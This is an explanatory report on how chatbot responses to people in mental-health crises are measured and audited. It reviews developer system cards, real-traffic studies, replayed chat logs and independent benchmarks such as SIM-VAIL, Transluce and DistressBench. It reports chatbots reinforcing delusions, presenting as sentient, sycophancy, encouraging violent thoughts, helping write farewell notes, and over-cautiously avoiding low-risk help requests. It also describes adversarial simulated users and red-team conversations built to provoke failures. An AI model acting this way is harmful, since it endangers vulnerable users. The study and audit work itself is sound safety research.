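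The product can change even when the model doesn't. On 9 June OpenAI began extending personalisation, which draws on a user's past chats, to people on its free and cheapest plans, according to its *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026). A test with no chat history would not detect any effect of that change.

Tests change too. GPT-5.3 Instant and the launch version of GPT-5.5 Instant both scored much lower in the August card than in the May card. OpenAI uses the latest versions of older models for its comparisons, so the models may have changed, but a harder test or a stricter judge would be a simpler explanation for both drops. The August card tests GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol in the same way, and shows a rise from 0.839 to 0.901. Comparing Sol's August score with GPT-5.5 Instant's 0.913 in May would wrongly suggest a slight decline.

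OpenAI's estimates for real traffic have the same problem. In April, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) put harassment violations at about 56 per 100,000 replies. In July, OpenAI put them at 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol but found no significant difference in harassment between the two models, so most of the sixfold drop must come from a change in method. OpenAI acknowledged that it had changed the method too much to fairly check its April forecasts against what happened.

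### Slingshot AI's 20,000 conversations

A company with a smaller, specialised product can examine its traffic more closely. Slingshot AI makes Ash, a chatbot for mental-health support. Stamatis and colleagues tested Ash on four published test sets, then examined 20,000 real conversations from September and December 2025 with users who had agreed to share their data for research.

In one of the tests, Ash gave harmful replies to 0.4 per cent of prompts about suicide and self-harm, 8.4 per cent of those about eating disorders and 9.9 per cent of those about substance use. GPT-5.2's rates were 29, 54 and 45 per cent respectively. When the researchers followed up by claiming the request was for a presentation, Ash's rate for suicide and self-harm rose to 10 per cent, closer to the 13 per cent for GPT-5 and 23 per cent for GPT-5.2.

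In real use, Ash has a second layer of protection. A classifier monitors the user's messages independently of the chatbot and shows a banner with crisis resources if it confirms a risk. To find cases that both layers missed, the researchers ran an automated judge on each conversation four times.

Insel's *Chatbot Safety* reports that the judge flagged 800 conversations, of which Ash's classifier had already caught 456. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and found signs of risk in 80. Ash itself had offered crisis resources in 77 of those. In the remaining three, users had mentioned self-harm without suicidal intent and received no crisis resources from either Ash or its classifier.

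Stamatis and colleagues report a miss rate of 0.38 per cent, but the same three conversations can produce very different rates.

| Conversations included | Calculation | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 3 ÷ 20,000 | 0.015% |
| Flagged by the automated judge | 3 ÷ 800 | 0.38% |
| Flagged by the judge, and either caught by the classifier or confirmed by clinicians | 3 ÷ 536 | 0.56% |
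| Confirmed by clinicians after the classifier had missed them | 3 ÷ 80 | 3.8% |

The 800 conversations include 264 in which clinicians found no risk, so Ash had nothing to miss in those. The last row shows how well the chatbot performed as a backup when the classifier failed. Because there were only three misses, the true figure for any row could also be up to about three times the one shown, given chance variation alone.

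These rates are all lower bounds, because clinicians in the main review saw only what the judge had flagged. If the judge, the classifier and Ash all missed a user's hint, nobody would have counted it. The researchers also raised the threshold for the December conversations because the September one had produced more false alarms than clinicians could handle. Clinicians received only the December conversations flagged in at least three of the four readings.

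In a separate check of 600 random conversations, only six (1 per cent) showed any risk. At that rate, about 200 of the full 20,000 conversations would have involved risk, and the three known misses would be 1.5 per cent of them. Six cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the true number of conversations involving risk could plausibly be from about 80 to 430.

The study's main conclusion is that test sets give far higher failure rates than real use. That is plausible, since few users write messages like those in a hostile test. But the study can't show how large the gap is, because the researchers counted different failures in each setting. In the tests, they ran Ash without its classifier and counted harmful or direct answers. In real use, they counted conversations in which the user saw no crisis resources, so a conversation with a harmful reply would have passed if a crisis banner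 also appeared.

Not every direct answer was a failure. Across 30 questions about suicide, Ash answered directly 11.27 per cent of the time, but it did so 93 per cent of the time when a user asked for advice about their own suicidal thoughts.

Slingshot AI has an interest in the result. Four of the six researchers work for the company, and a fifth received some of his research funding from it. The researchers can't release the conversations without exposing users, so outsiders can't repeat the review. The participants chose to share their data and may differ from Ash's other users.

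Insel, a psychiatrist who directed the US National Institute of Mental Health for 13 years, found the results reassuring but noted that they were a lower bound. He also pointed out that there is little evidence that crisis resources work, which limits any study that counts offering them as success. In the only study of uptake he knew of, about a third of users said they would follow through, and nobody verified how many did.

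### Chat logs from people who were harmed

Outside researchers can't sample ChatGPT's traffic, but users can share their conversations with them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm, or whose families did. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Some participants answered a public survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a Canadian nonprofit that supports people harmed by AI.

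The researchers developed 28 labels for what users and chatbots did and had a language model apply them. After correction for chance, the model's agreement with human labels was 0.57, close to the 0.61 among the humans. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of their messages. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2 per cent of theirs, and more than 80 per cent of their messages showed signs of sycophancy. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases.

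These percentages can't give a failure rate for ChatGPT. The participants came forward because something had gone wrong, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. The study also had no comparison group. If chatbots were just as sycophantic with people who came to no harm, the 80 per cent figure would not help to explain why these 19 people were harmed.

The logs are more useful for deciding what to test. Conversations tended to continue much longer after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, which suggests that testers should look at how chatbots respond to affection as well as to delusions. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports an estimate by Etienne Brisson, founder of the Human Line Project, that only about 5 per cent of the cases the project has collected began with someone seeking therapy.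 Brisson acknowledges that people choose whether to submit their stories, but a test in which every simulated user starts by asking for emotional support would probably still miss many conversations like these.

Transcripts in lawsuits, such as the Raine case, go through a second round of selection because lawyers quote the passages that help their side. Grading every reply in the full log would still give a failure rate for only one user.

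Researchers can also replay donated conversations to newer models. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people in the Stanford logs. Most of the stretches were chosen because the original chatbot had behaved badly. At each user message, the model under test read the real conversation so far and wrote the next reply. The original replies showed delusion-related behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief, 86.2 per cent of the time, compared with 15.6 per cent for GPT-5.4's replies.

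GPT-4o had written most of the original replies whose source was known, but when the researchers ran it again on the same conversations, its rate was only 50.3 per cent. They had expected this selection effect because they had deliberately picked harmful conversations. The rerun also used the API, so a different version of GPT-4o or the absence of ChatGPT's memory may have lowered the rate too. About half of the apparent improvement from the original replies to GPT-5.4 also appeared in the GPT-4o rerun.

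The replays also offer some of the best evidence on long conversations, because the earlier messages are real. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. The longer test could include only conversations that were long enough, so part of the rise may be due to differences between those conversations and the shorter ones.

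## What independent audits of crisis responses have found

Outsiders can rarely study a chatbot's live traffic, and donated chat logs come mostly from people who came to harm. Most outside evidence about current chatbots therefore comes from independent audits, in which someone other than the developer designs a test, runs it and publishes the results. Between August 2025 and October 2026, the largest test grew from 30 short questions to more than 50,000 simulated conversations. Each audit counts different failures, so a chatbot with a high failure rate in one audit may be better than a chatbot with a low rate in another.

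### Single questions about suicide

On 26 August 2025, the day the Raine family sued OpenAI, the journal *Psychiatric Services* published an audit by Ryan McBain of RAND, a US nonprofit research organisation, and his colleagues. According to *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* (Petrova, 2025), the team wrote 30 questions about suicide, and 13 mental-health clinicians rated the risk that a direct answer would help someone to harm themselves. The team sorted the questions into five risk levels by average rating. It then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times, and judged whether each of the 9,000 responses answered directly.

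| Questions | Direct answers, ChatGPT | Direct answers, Claude | Direct answers, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low risk | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| High risk | 78% | 69% | 20% |
| Very high risk | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All three chatbots refused the most dangerous questions every time. ChatGPT and Claude did much worse at the level below, where they often answered questions about how lethal different methods are. ChatGPT was also too cautious in places. It directly answered only 73 per cent of low-risk questions, slightly below its rate for high-risk ones, and tended to avoid questions from people looking for help. According to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*, it avoided a request for good online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. When it suggested a hotline, it gave an outdated number instead of 988.

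The audit's results for ChatGPT came from GPT-4o mini, a small model that the researchers accessed through Microsoft's cloud service in October 2024. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro through similar services, so none of the three models had its app's system prompt or safeguards. McBain told 404 Media that Adam Raine's experience was consistent with the results. But Raine had long conversations with the full GPT-4o in the app, while the audit tested single questions on a different model.

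GPT-4o got full marks for self-harm on OpenAI's older single-prompt test. This is consistent with RAND's results if the test's requests were as blatant as RAND's most dangerous questions, which GPT-4o mini also refused. A company's policy may allow a model to answer many of the high-risk questions because nurses and novelists ask them too, but RAND's clinicians were judging what could happen if the person asking was suicidal.

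The chatbots RAND tested never directly answered very-high-risk questions. In the 2026 comparison by Cantor and colleagues, five newer chatbots directly answered about a quarter of such questions through the API, although the five included Grok and Llama, which RAND had not tested.

The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* compares four studies of chatbots with clinical benchmarks and reports that chatbots perform adequately when risk is very high or very low but fail at the levels in between. Some of its examples don't fit that summary. In one study of cases involving veterans, ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini, taken together, underrated the most acute cases and overrated the least acute. It is also easier to refuse an obviously dangerous request than to judge how much danger a particular person is in.

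The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning nonprofit, tested in 2025 whether GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o. It gave both models 120 prompts and counted 63 harmful answers from GPT-5 (53 per cent) and 52 from GPT-4o (43 per cent). OpenAI objected that the test used the API rather than ChatGPT and did not reflect changes the company had made in early October.

The version tested matters because GPT-5 did much better on OpenAI's own mental-health test after the October update, but that doesn't make the earlier result wrong for people who used the August version. However, a difference of 11 answers is weak evidence that GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o. If each model had received its own random set of 120 prompts, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 15 per cent of the time. With the same prompts for both, the result would be statistically significant only if the models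 differed on no more than 31 of them. The August version of GPT-5 scored slightly better than GPT-4o on OpenAI's own self-harm tests, but the scores come from different system cards, so that lead is uncertain too.

### A crisis banner that came and went

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within weeks, about 40 million people were using it daily, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the consumer product, including the crisis banner that API tests leave out.

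In the main test, ChatGPT Health had to judge how urgently a patient should seek care. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers ran each in 16 variants that changed details such as the patient's race or whether a friend had played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies. Those responses covered only two conditions, severe asthma and a complication of diabetes. In a supplementary test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke, ChatGPT Health made no such error in 128 responses.

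The finding about suicide began with one of these cases, a 27-year-old who had had suicidal thoughts for weeks and had a method in mind. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only his symptoms, but in none when the researchers added normal blood-test results. Those results had no bearing on his danger, and the chatbot's written advice was equally urgent in both versions. The study doesn't show how the banner works, but a classifier might have classified a message full of laboratory values as a purely medical question.

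The researchers then examined 224 responses to suicidal-ideation cases, covering 16 variants of each of 14 versions. The banner appeared in only four of the 14 versions.

The study shows that describing a method did not reliably trigger the banner, which is a serious problem. Girish Nadkarni, Mount Sinai's chief AI officer and one of the study's authors, told Gizmodo that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk", but the evidence for an inversion is weak. The banner appeared in one of the six versions in which the patient had identified a method, and in three of the other eight. Because whole versions failed to trigger it, the comparison rests on 14 cases, not 224 independent responses. If four banners were assigned to the 14 versions at random, one or none would fall on those six about 41 per cent of the time.

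Digital Health Insights reports that OpenAI welcomed the research but said it did not reflect how people should use the tool. ChatGPT Health is meant to ask follow-up questions, but the researchers sent one prompt and required it to choose between four levels of urgency. The researchers replied that they had given it clear, standardised information, which real patients often don't provide.

OpenAI's argument is stronger for asthma than for suicide. A follow-up question could reveal that someone's breathing is getting worse, but a person who describes a suicide plan in the first message may never send another. Readers could not have found this problem in a system card's standard scores, because OpenAI normally tests its models without banners.

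### Replies that amplify a vulnerability

A banner can only help if a classifier recognises a crisis, and some harmful conversations may never contain an obvious one. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) used a test called SIM-VAIL to look for conversations in which ordinary supportiveness makes a particular illness worse. They call this pattern a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop.

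An earlier version of the study, *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (2026), gives examples. A user with mania describes exciting plans that leave little time for sleep. The chatbot's enthusiasm encourages her to take on more and sleep even less. A user with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) asks whether something has contaminated him. The chatbot reassures him, and his relief teaches him to ask again. A grader who saw only one of these replies might find nothing wrong with it.

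To search for such loops, the researchers combined five vulnerabilities with six things a user might want from the chatbot. The vulnerabilities were depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and insecure attachment (a persistent fear of abandonment). The users' aims included having a belief confirmed, getting permission for a risky action and becoming closer to the chatbot. The researchers ran each of the 30 combinations three times with each of nine models, for a total of 810 conversations. They used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models, so they did not test the consumer apps.

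Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user, with instructions to stay in character while trying to provoke a safety failure. Each conversation ended after ten exchanges, or earlier if the simulated user judged that it had succeeded. Another Claude model rated the chatbot's behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

The chatbots' behaviour was most concerning with simulated users who had psychosis or mania and least concerning with those who had OCD. It was also less concerning when a mentally healthy simulated user pursued the same aims. Users who glorified extreme states, became dependent on the chatbot or wanted help with risky actions got worse replies than those who wanted reassurance. These results support the OCD example less than the mania one. Either the chatbots handled requests for reassurance fairly well, or the judge considered excessive reassurance a minor problem.

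The scores rose as conversations went on, especially with mania and psychosis. The simulated user was trying to provoke a failure, so part of the rise may have come from it pushing harder. An additional experiment gives better evidence that early replies matter, because replacing one concerning early reply made later exchanges safer, according to the University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work.

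Newer models generally scored better than older ones from the same developer, except for Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for concerning behaviour, at 1.02, almost the best possible. GPT-5 came next at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest score.

Since Claude models had also played the user and judged the replies, the researchers repeated the test of Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Sonnet's score rose to 1.90. They concluded that favouritism between Claude models could not explain Sonnet's lead, but they compared the new score with other models' scores from the Claude-run test, which might also have changed with GPT-5. However, in a separate check, GPT-5.2's ratings of the conversations correlated at 0.91 with Claude's, so the choice of judge probably made little difference to the ranking.

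The 27 clinicians, who gave 488 ratings in total, agreed less. The correlation was 0.41 between two clinicians rating the same exchange and 0.49 between a clinician and the automated judge. They considered the conversations realistic and described only 1 per cent as clearly artificial.

Sonnet 4.5 did much worse in Anthropic's own tests than in the independent audit. It failed more than a fifth of the multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, and it rarely corrected course in the stress test for sycophancy.

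The two sets of results could both be right because the tests differed. SIM-VAIL started each conversation from scratch, while Anthropic's stress tests made the model continue from an older model's replies. SIM-VAIL's simulated users also never directly asked for self-harm instructions. As the University of Oxford cautions, a deliberately provocative test can't show how often any of these models fails in ordinary use.

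### The fall in delusion reinforcement

Transluce tested far more models than Weilnhammer and colleagues did. Its August 2026 evaluation covered 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026 by eight developers, including Meta, SpaceXAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Because the same simulated users talked to old and new models, the results show whether models improved or worsened more clearly than scores from separate system cards do.

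More than 30 clinical experts helped Transluce define and check the 14 behaviours in its test. Seven have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The other seven are more exploratory, and the team noticed some of them only while running the evaluation. A high rate for an exploratory behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of danger.

The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and did more to connect users with human support. The newest models reinforced delusions and mania in about 2 to 36 per cent of conversations, compared with 69 to 82 per cent for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

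Other evidence makes a large improvement credible. Moore and colleagues' replays of real conversations also showed a large fall from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. Anthropic reported a fall of 70 to 85 per cent from Opus 4.1 to its successors. Applied to Transluce's rates for the older models, that fall would leave roughly 10 to 25 per cent, well within the range for the newest models. This is only a rough check because the measures differ.

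Newer models are safer as a group, but they vary too widely to choose between them on that basis alone. With the same set of simulated users, the worst new model reinforced delusions or mania about 18 times as often as the best.

OpenAI's published scores look better than most of this range, partly because OpenAI scores individual messages and Transluce scores whole conversations. In OpenAI's simulated conversations about psychosis and mania, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the policy in 1.9 per cent of messages. That could mean a violation in between 2 and 19 per cent of ten-reply conversations. OpenAI's near-perfect score and a double-digit rate in an independent audit could therefore describe the same behaviour.

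The developers did not dispute the findings in their statements to Axios. OpenAI said the report "shows encouraging progress" and that it had more work under way. Anthropic said such reports help show where its safeguards work and where they can improve. Google described its approach to crisis support in general terms and said Gemini was continuing to improve.

### Recognising a crisis without doing everything it requires

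A chatbot that no longer encourages suicide or agrees with a delusion may still do too little to help. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 25 models did what clinicians thought each situation required. The researchers worked for Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations for AI systems.

Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages for 718 conversations, which range from grief and loneliness to the aftermath of a suicide attempt. A language model drafted a scoring rubric for most of them, and the clinicians rewrote nearly 90 per cent of the drafted criteria and added many of their own. There are 6,901 criteria in all, each with a weight for its importance in that conversation. A model's score on a conversation is

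score = total weight of the criteria it meets ÷ total weight of all criteria

For example, a rubric might give 18 points for naming the 988 line, 12 for acknowledging the user's pain and 5 for avoiding judgement. A reply that met the last two criteria but left out 988 would score 17 out of 35, or 49 per cent.

In most of the 419 multi-turn conversations, the user sends three messages. A panel of three automated judges reads the whole exchange but grades only the final reply. The panel agreed with individual clinicians slightly more than the clinicians agreed with one another.

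The median model scored 71.4 per cent and the best, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4 per cent. The table shows the median share of weighted criteria that models met for each kind of behaviour.

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
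| Give suitable sources of help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Take steps to calm the situation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Say that it isn't a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The second row is the closest to OpenAI's not_unsafe, and its median of 94.5 per cent is similar to the scores OpenAI publishes for self-harm. The overall score of 71 per cent doesn't contradict those scores, because it also covers calming the user and finding suitable help, which a test for policy violations leaves out.

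The last row matters less than it seems. The drafting model was told to include disclaimers in every rubric, whether or not a clinician would have thought of one. Removing the disclaimers raised the models' scores by at most 3.9 points and did not change their ranking.

### What the 35 per cent figure means

The most widely reported result is from Rein and colleagues, who found that models missed at least one suitable source of help or safety step in 35.3 per cent of the conversations in which they had fully recognised the crisis. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), published in TIME, reported that chatbots often fail to refer users to resources. The 35.3 per cent includes conversations with only one omission, so the result is much milder than a third of people in crisis getting no referral.

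In 94.5 per cent of a random sample of 200 of these conversations, the chatbot had encouraged the user to contact a crisis line, an emergency service, a professional or someone they trusted. It often gave general advice where the clinicians wanted it to name a specific service, or mentioned help earlier in the conversation but not in its final reply.

Multiplying the sample's results by 35.3 per cent gives a better idea of how often models failed to offer help after recognising a crisis.

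| Failure | Share of the 200 sampled conversations | Estimated share of all conversations with a fully recognised crisis |
|---|---|---|
| At least one clinician-specified resource step missing | 100% | 35.3% |
| No route to human help in the final reply | 18% | 6.4% |
| No route adequate to the user's risk | 8% | 2.8% |
| No route to human help at all | 5.5% | 1.9% |

The estimates in the last three rows assume that replies meeting every resource criterion offered adequate help. All four figures also leave out the roughly one-third of conversations in which the model did not meet every criterion for recognising the crisis, and help may have been missing more often in those.

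Judging only the final reply makes some failures look worse than they are, because it ignores help given earlier in the conversation. Someone who received a helpline number a minute earlier can still scroll up and use it. Judging this way isn't unreasonable, though, since repeating the number may be right if the person's danger has increased.

Rein and colleagues also tested whether the models could recognise what they had left out. They showed each of 22 models its own reply beside one that met a criterion it had missed. For 85 per cent of the missing points, the model could identify which reply met the criterion when shown the criterion's wording, but did not judge that reply to be better. When the missing step concerned sources of help, the models explicitly defended leaving it out in 39 per cent of their explanations.

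The models therefore usually interpreted the requirement correctly but rejected it. The experiment can't show whether they were wrong or the clinicians wanted more than a distressed person could use. Even when given its own explanation of the problem and asked to try again, a model met the criterion it had missed only 53 per cent of the time.

### Long answers and blank ones

Longer replies scored higher on DistressBench, partly because they have room to meet more criteria. Muse Spark 1.2 typically wrote 747 words, compared with 320 for the median model. A statistical adjustment for length moved it from first place to seventh. The adjustment may be too severe, since a safety plan takes space, but a very long answer could be hard to read in a crisis. Anthropic instructs Opus 5 to keep replies short, which could make the app better for users but lower its score on DistressBench.

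Meta made the three highest-scoring models. It bought a large minority stake in Scale AI in 2025, and one of the three judges was a Meta model. When the researchers regraded the replies with a panel that included no Meta model, the top five models and their order stayed the same, so bias in that judge doesn't explain the result.

Unusually, Claude Fable 5 returned a blank reply in 7.5 per cent of attempts. Blanks were most common in conversations where the user became increasingly agitated, at 34.2 per cent, and rare when the user was planning suicide, at 0.8 per cent. A test that counted refusals as safe would have scored every blank as safe. The researchers think a filter blocked the replies, but could not tell whether it belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to reach the model, so people using Claude's own app may never have encountered the problem.

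Fable 5.1 scored 71.6 per cent overall and Fable 5 scored 69.4, but Fable 5.1 led because it returned fewer blank responses. On the 668 conversations that both models answered, Fable 5 scored higher, with 74.9 per cent against 72.6. Anthropic's API tests of whole conversations were too small to detect a difference of this size.

### Distress behind an ordinary request

Many of the failures Transluce still found in newer models began with a practical task. For example, a user might ask for help with a short story about suicide that includes details matching what they have said about their own life, and models often wrote it. The few remaining cases in which models helped a user prepare for death mostly involved similar tasks, such as writing farewell notes to family members.

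Axios reports that these replies increasingly mix help with harm. A model may urge the user to seek support and then write the note anyway. This is an improvement on older models, which were more likely to supply the material without expressing concern, but including a hotline number doesn't make the rest of the reply safe.

Separate rates for help and harm can hide how often a chatbot does both in the same conversation. If a chatbot refers users to human help in 90 per cent of conversations and supplies harmful material in 40 per cent, at least 30 per cent of conversations must contain both. A grader checking only for referrals would score the chatbot at 90 per cent and might conclude that few users were at risk. Researchers can count the overlap in Transluce's data because Transluce published the transcripts and the judges' results.

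A second weakness is in handling distress that the user only hints at. Mpathic, a company that works with AI developers, found that models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than subtle signs, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). All the models did worse on eating disorders, where they missed less obvious but important clues. Common Sense Media (2025) likewise found that responses to suicidal thoughts had improved significantly, but chatbots still missed signs of other common conditions. In SAFE-Teen, chatbots failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk about half the time.

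Not every audit fits this pattern.

| Audit | When the danger was plainer | When it was less plain |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2025 | No direct answers to very-high-risk questions | Direct answers to 20 to 78% of high-risk questions |
| Transluce | Newer models almost never endorsed suicide | Models often helped with stories and farewell notes |
| ChatGPT Health | Banner in 1 of 6 cases with a method in mind | Banner in 3 of the other 8 |
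| Rein and colleagues | Average score of 70.7% for explicitly harmful intent | Average score of 71.6% for borderline intent |

In the last two rows of the table, responses were no better when the danger was stated more plainly. The ChatGPT Health result is about a banner rather than the chatbot's words, and a separate program may have controlled the banner. DistressBench gives each conversation its own rubric, so a model may respond better to a plain threat but score no higher if clinicians expect more from the response. The results show that a chatbot can fail someone who has stated the danger clearly, but not that hints are as easy to recognise as plain statements.

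Longer conversations give testers more chances to build the kind of trust in which these failures occur. In a separate part of DistressBench, trained testers held 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and tried to make it behave badly. They found violations in 18, most often sycophantic replies to a crisis, followed by encouragement of emotional dependence and delusion reinforcement. This shows that a skilled tester could usually find a serious failure in that model, but 20 deliberately hostile conversations with one model can't give a general failure rate.

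Most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies, so OpenAI has begun to test a wider range of situations itself. Its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (23 September 2026) presents an open benchmark, developed with more than 80 mental-health experts, that includes everyday stress, difficult relationships and supporting someone else. Auditors can also use the benchmark, but it is not an independent test because OpenAI designed it.

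A wider test still needs a defensible rule for creative writing. Many people write about suicide because they are novelists, students or grieving relatives, and a chatbot that refused them all would score well on Transluce's measure while failing people who were in no danger. Transluce calls this a grey area. An auditor could check for both needless refusals and unsafe help by giving a chatbot the same request twice, once after messages that suggest the story is about the user's own death and once after messages that don't, and comparing the replies.

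## Who may check the developers, and what they must disclose

Most independent audits of crisis responses use access that anyone can buy, such as an API key or a subscription. To find out how often a chatbot fails real users, an auditor needs data that the developer holds, and will usually have to accept the developer's terms to get it. Lawmakers have started to require some disclosure, but little of it resembles the scores in a system card.

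### What an outsider can obtain

| Access | What an auditor can learn | What stays hidden | Who grants it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public API or app account | How the model or app responds to test messages | How it responds to real users | Anyone can sign up |
| Special access to the app | How the app and the API differ, over many conversations | How it responds to real users | Developer |
| Anonymised usage patterns | How people usually raise a subject | How often the replies were bad | Developer |
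| Raw conversations | Failure rates in real use | What happened to the user afterwards | Developer, or users who donate their logs |

Testing a chatbot through its public app is slow, because testers may have to copy every message by hand, as Kirgis and colleagues' assistants did. Special access can remove that delay.

The difference is much greater for raw conversations. In 2025, Anthropic randomly sampled 4,459,238 conversations to study how people use Claude for support and companionship. If one in 2,000 involved a risk of suicide, that sample would contain about 2,200 such conversations. The Human Line Project helped Moore and colleagues find donated logs. It has collected almost 450 stories, which Mills Rodrigo describes as the largest such collection outside the companies.

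### Transluce's agreements with three developers

Transluce's August 2026 evaluation is the best-documented case of special access in this field. Transluce released its transcripts, simulated users, grading rubrics and more than a million judging results. It also published a template of the legal agreements it signed with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and disclosed the conditions it worked under and how they might affect its independence, access and transparency.

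The disclosure follows AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations that the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators, issued in December 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page, so it was reporting against a standard that its own network wrote.

The contract terms that matter most to a reader cover who pays and what the company may review or withhold. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies, offers a standard for both. It rules out any payment that depends on the findings and any other significant business with the company. Under its conditions, the evaluator keeps full editorial control. The company may ask for redactions for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or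 public safety.

Embarrassment is not on that list, but a company might try to use the broad category of intellectual property to hide the make-up of a test set or the rules that trigger a crisis banner.

Even a short delay can make a result less useful. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant twice in the 50 days after its launch, so a 60-day review would have left readers with results for a version that ChatGPT no longer used.

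Transluce published findings that were unflattering to all three companies, including that their apps were not generally safer than their APIs. This is some evidence that the companies could not block unfavourable results. Readers can also check the published measurements against the transcripts, but they can't learn from the transcripts whether a company refused to allow a test.

Transluce said on a fundraising page that earned revenue made up about 20 per cent of its funding, and that donations help it put the public interest first when commercial incentives diverge. The 20 per cent figure covers the whole organisation and doesn't show who paid for the mental-health evaluation.

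### Gaps in AEF-1

AEF-1 requires that the company under test did not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and that the evaluator disclosed potential conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1's checks are too narrow. One question on the checklist is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously" work for the company or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month, or is negotiating for a job there, could truthfully answer no.

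Bak-Coleman's examples include a co-author of Transluce's mental-health report who had previously consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, one of the models in the report, lists this person as a contributor. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months.

The example doesn't show that the results were biased. The consulting was on a different subject, and GPT-4o did badly in the evaluation. But a bad score for an old model makes its successors look better, so readers have reason to want to know about the connection.

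Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator, although it requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's stake. This matters for an evaluation like Transluce's, which compares eight developers.

Bak-Coleman (2026) makes a wider criticism of the forum in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, describing former AI company staff at its member organisations, overlapping boards, and funding from charities linked to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk. These ties could bias evaluators towards leniency if they used to work for AI companies, or towards alarming results if their donors fear AI.

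### Privacy, access and independence

An auditor can avoid most of these problems by asking the company for nothing. Common Sense Media gives companies no say in what it tests, how it scores or what it publishes. But it can only test what an ordinary user can reach, so it can't estimate how often a chatbot fails in real use.

Other evaluators accept company money but limit the amount. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, caps revenue from for-profit developers at 10 per cent of its annual total, according to its page *We are committed to transparency*. FAR.AI may withhold a finding, such as details of a flaw that the developer hasn't yet fixed, to prevent clear harm, but not to protect a company from its competitors.

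A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have the leading companies pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator depended on the company it was testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues for an independent body to provide accreditation and funding. It says AI safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors they have chosen. That claim is too strong for mental health, where RAND and Common Sense Media chose their own tests, but it is accurate for any question that requires internal data.

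Even if a common fund paid for audits, an auditor whom the company could turn away next year would have a reason to be lenient this year. The AI Evaluator Forum therefore asks for protection against retaliation as well as secure funding. It also asks that embedded evaluators get the same access as a company's own highly privileged staff, except to sensitive customer data. That exception could cover users' conversations, which are the most useful evidence of how chatbots respond to people in crisis.

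The auditor could write the grading program and have the developer run it on real traffic and return only totals, so that no outsider would read users' messages. To check that the program had run properly, the auditor could plant test conversations in the traffic without telling the developer which they were. If the auditor planted 200 conversations that showed a risk of suicide and the program found 180, it would have caught 90 per cent, with a margin of error from about 85 to 93 per cent. The check would work only as well as the planted conversations resembled real ones.

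### What the law requires

California's SB 243 comes closest to requiring useful data on crisis responses. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, it could plausibly cover ChatGPT as well as apps that offer a virtual partner.

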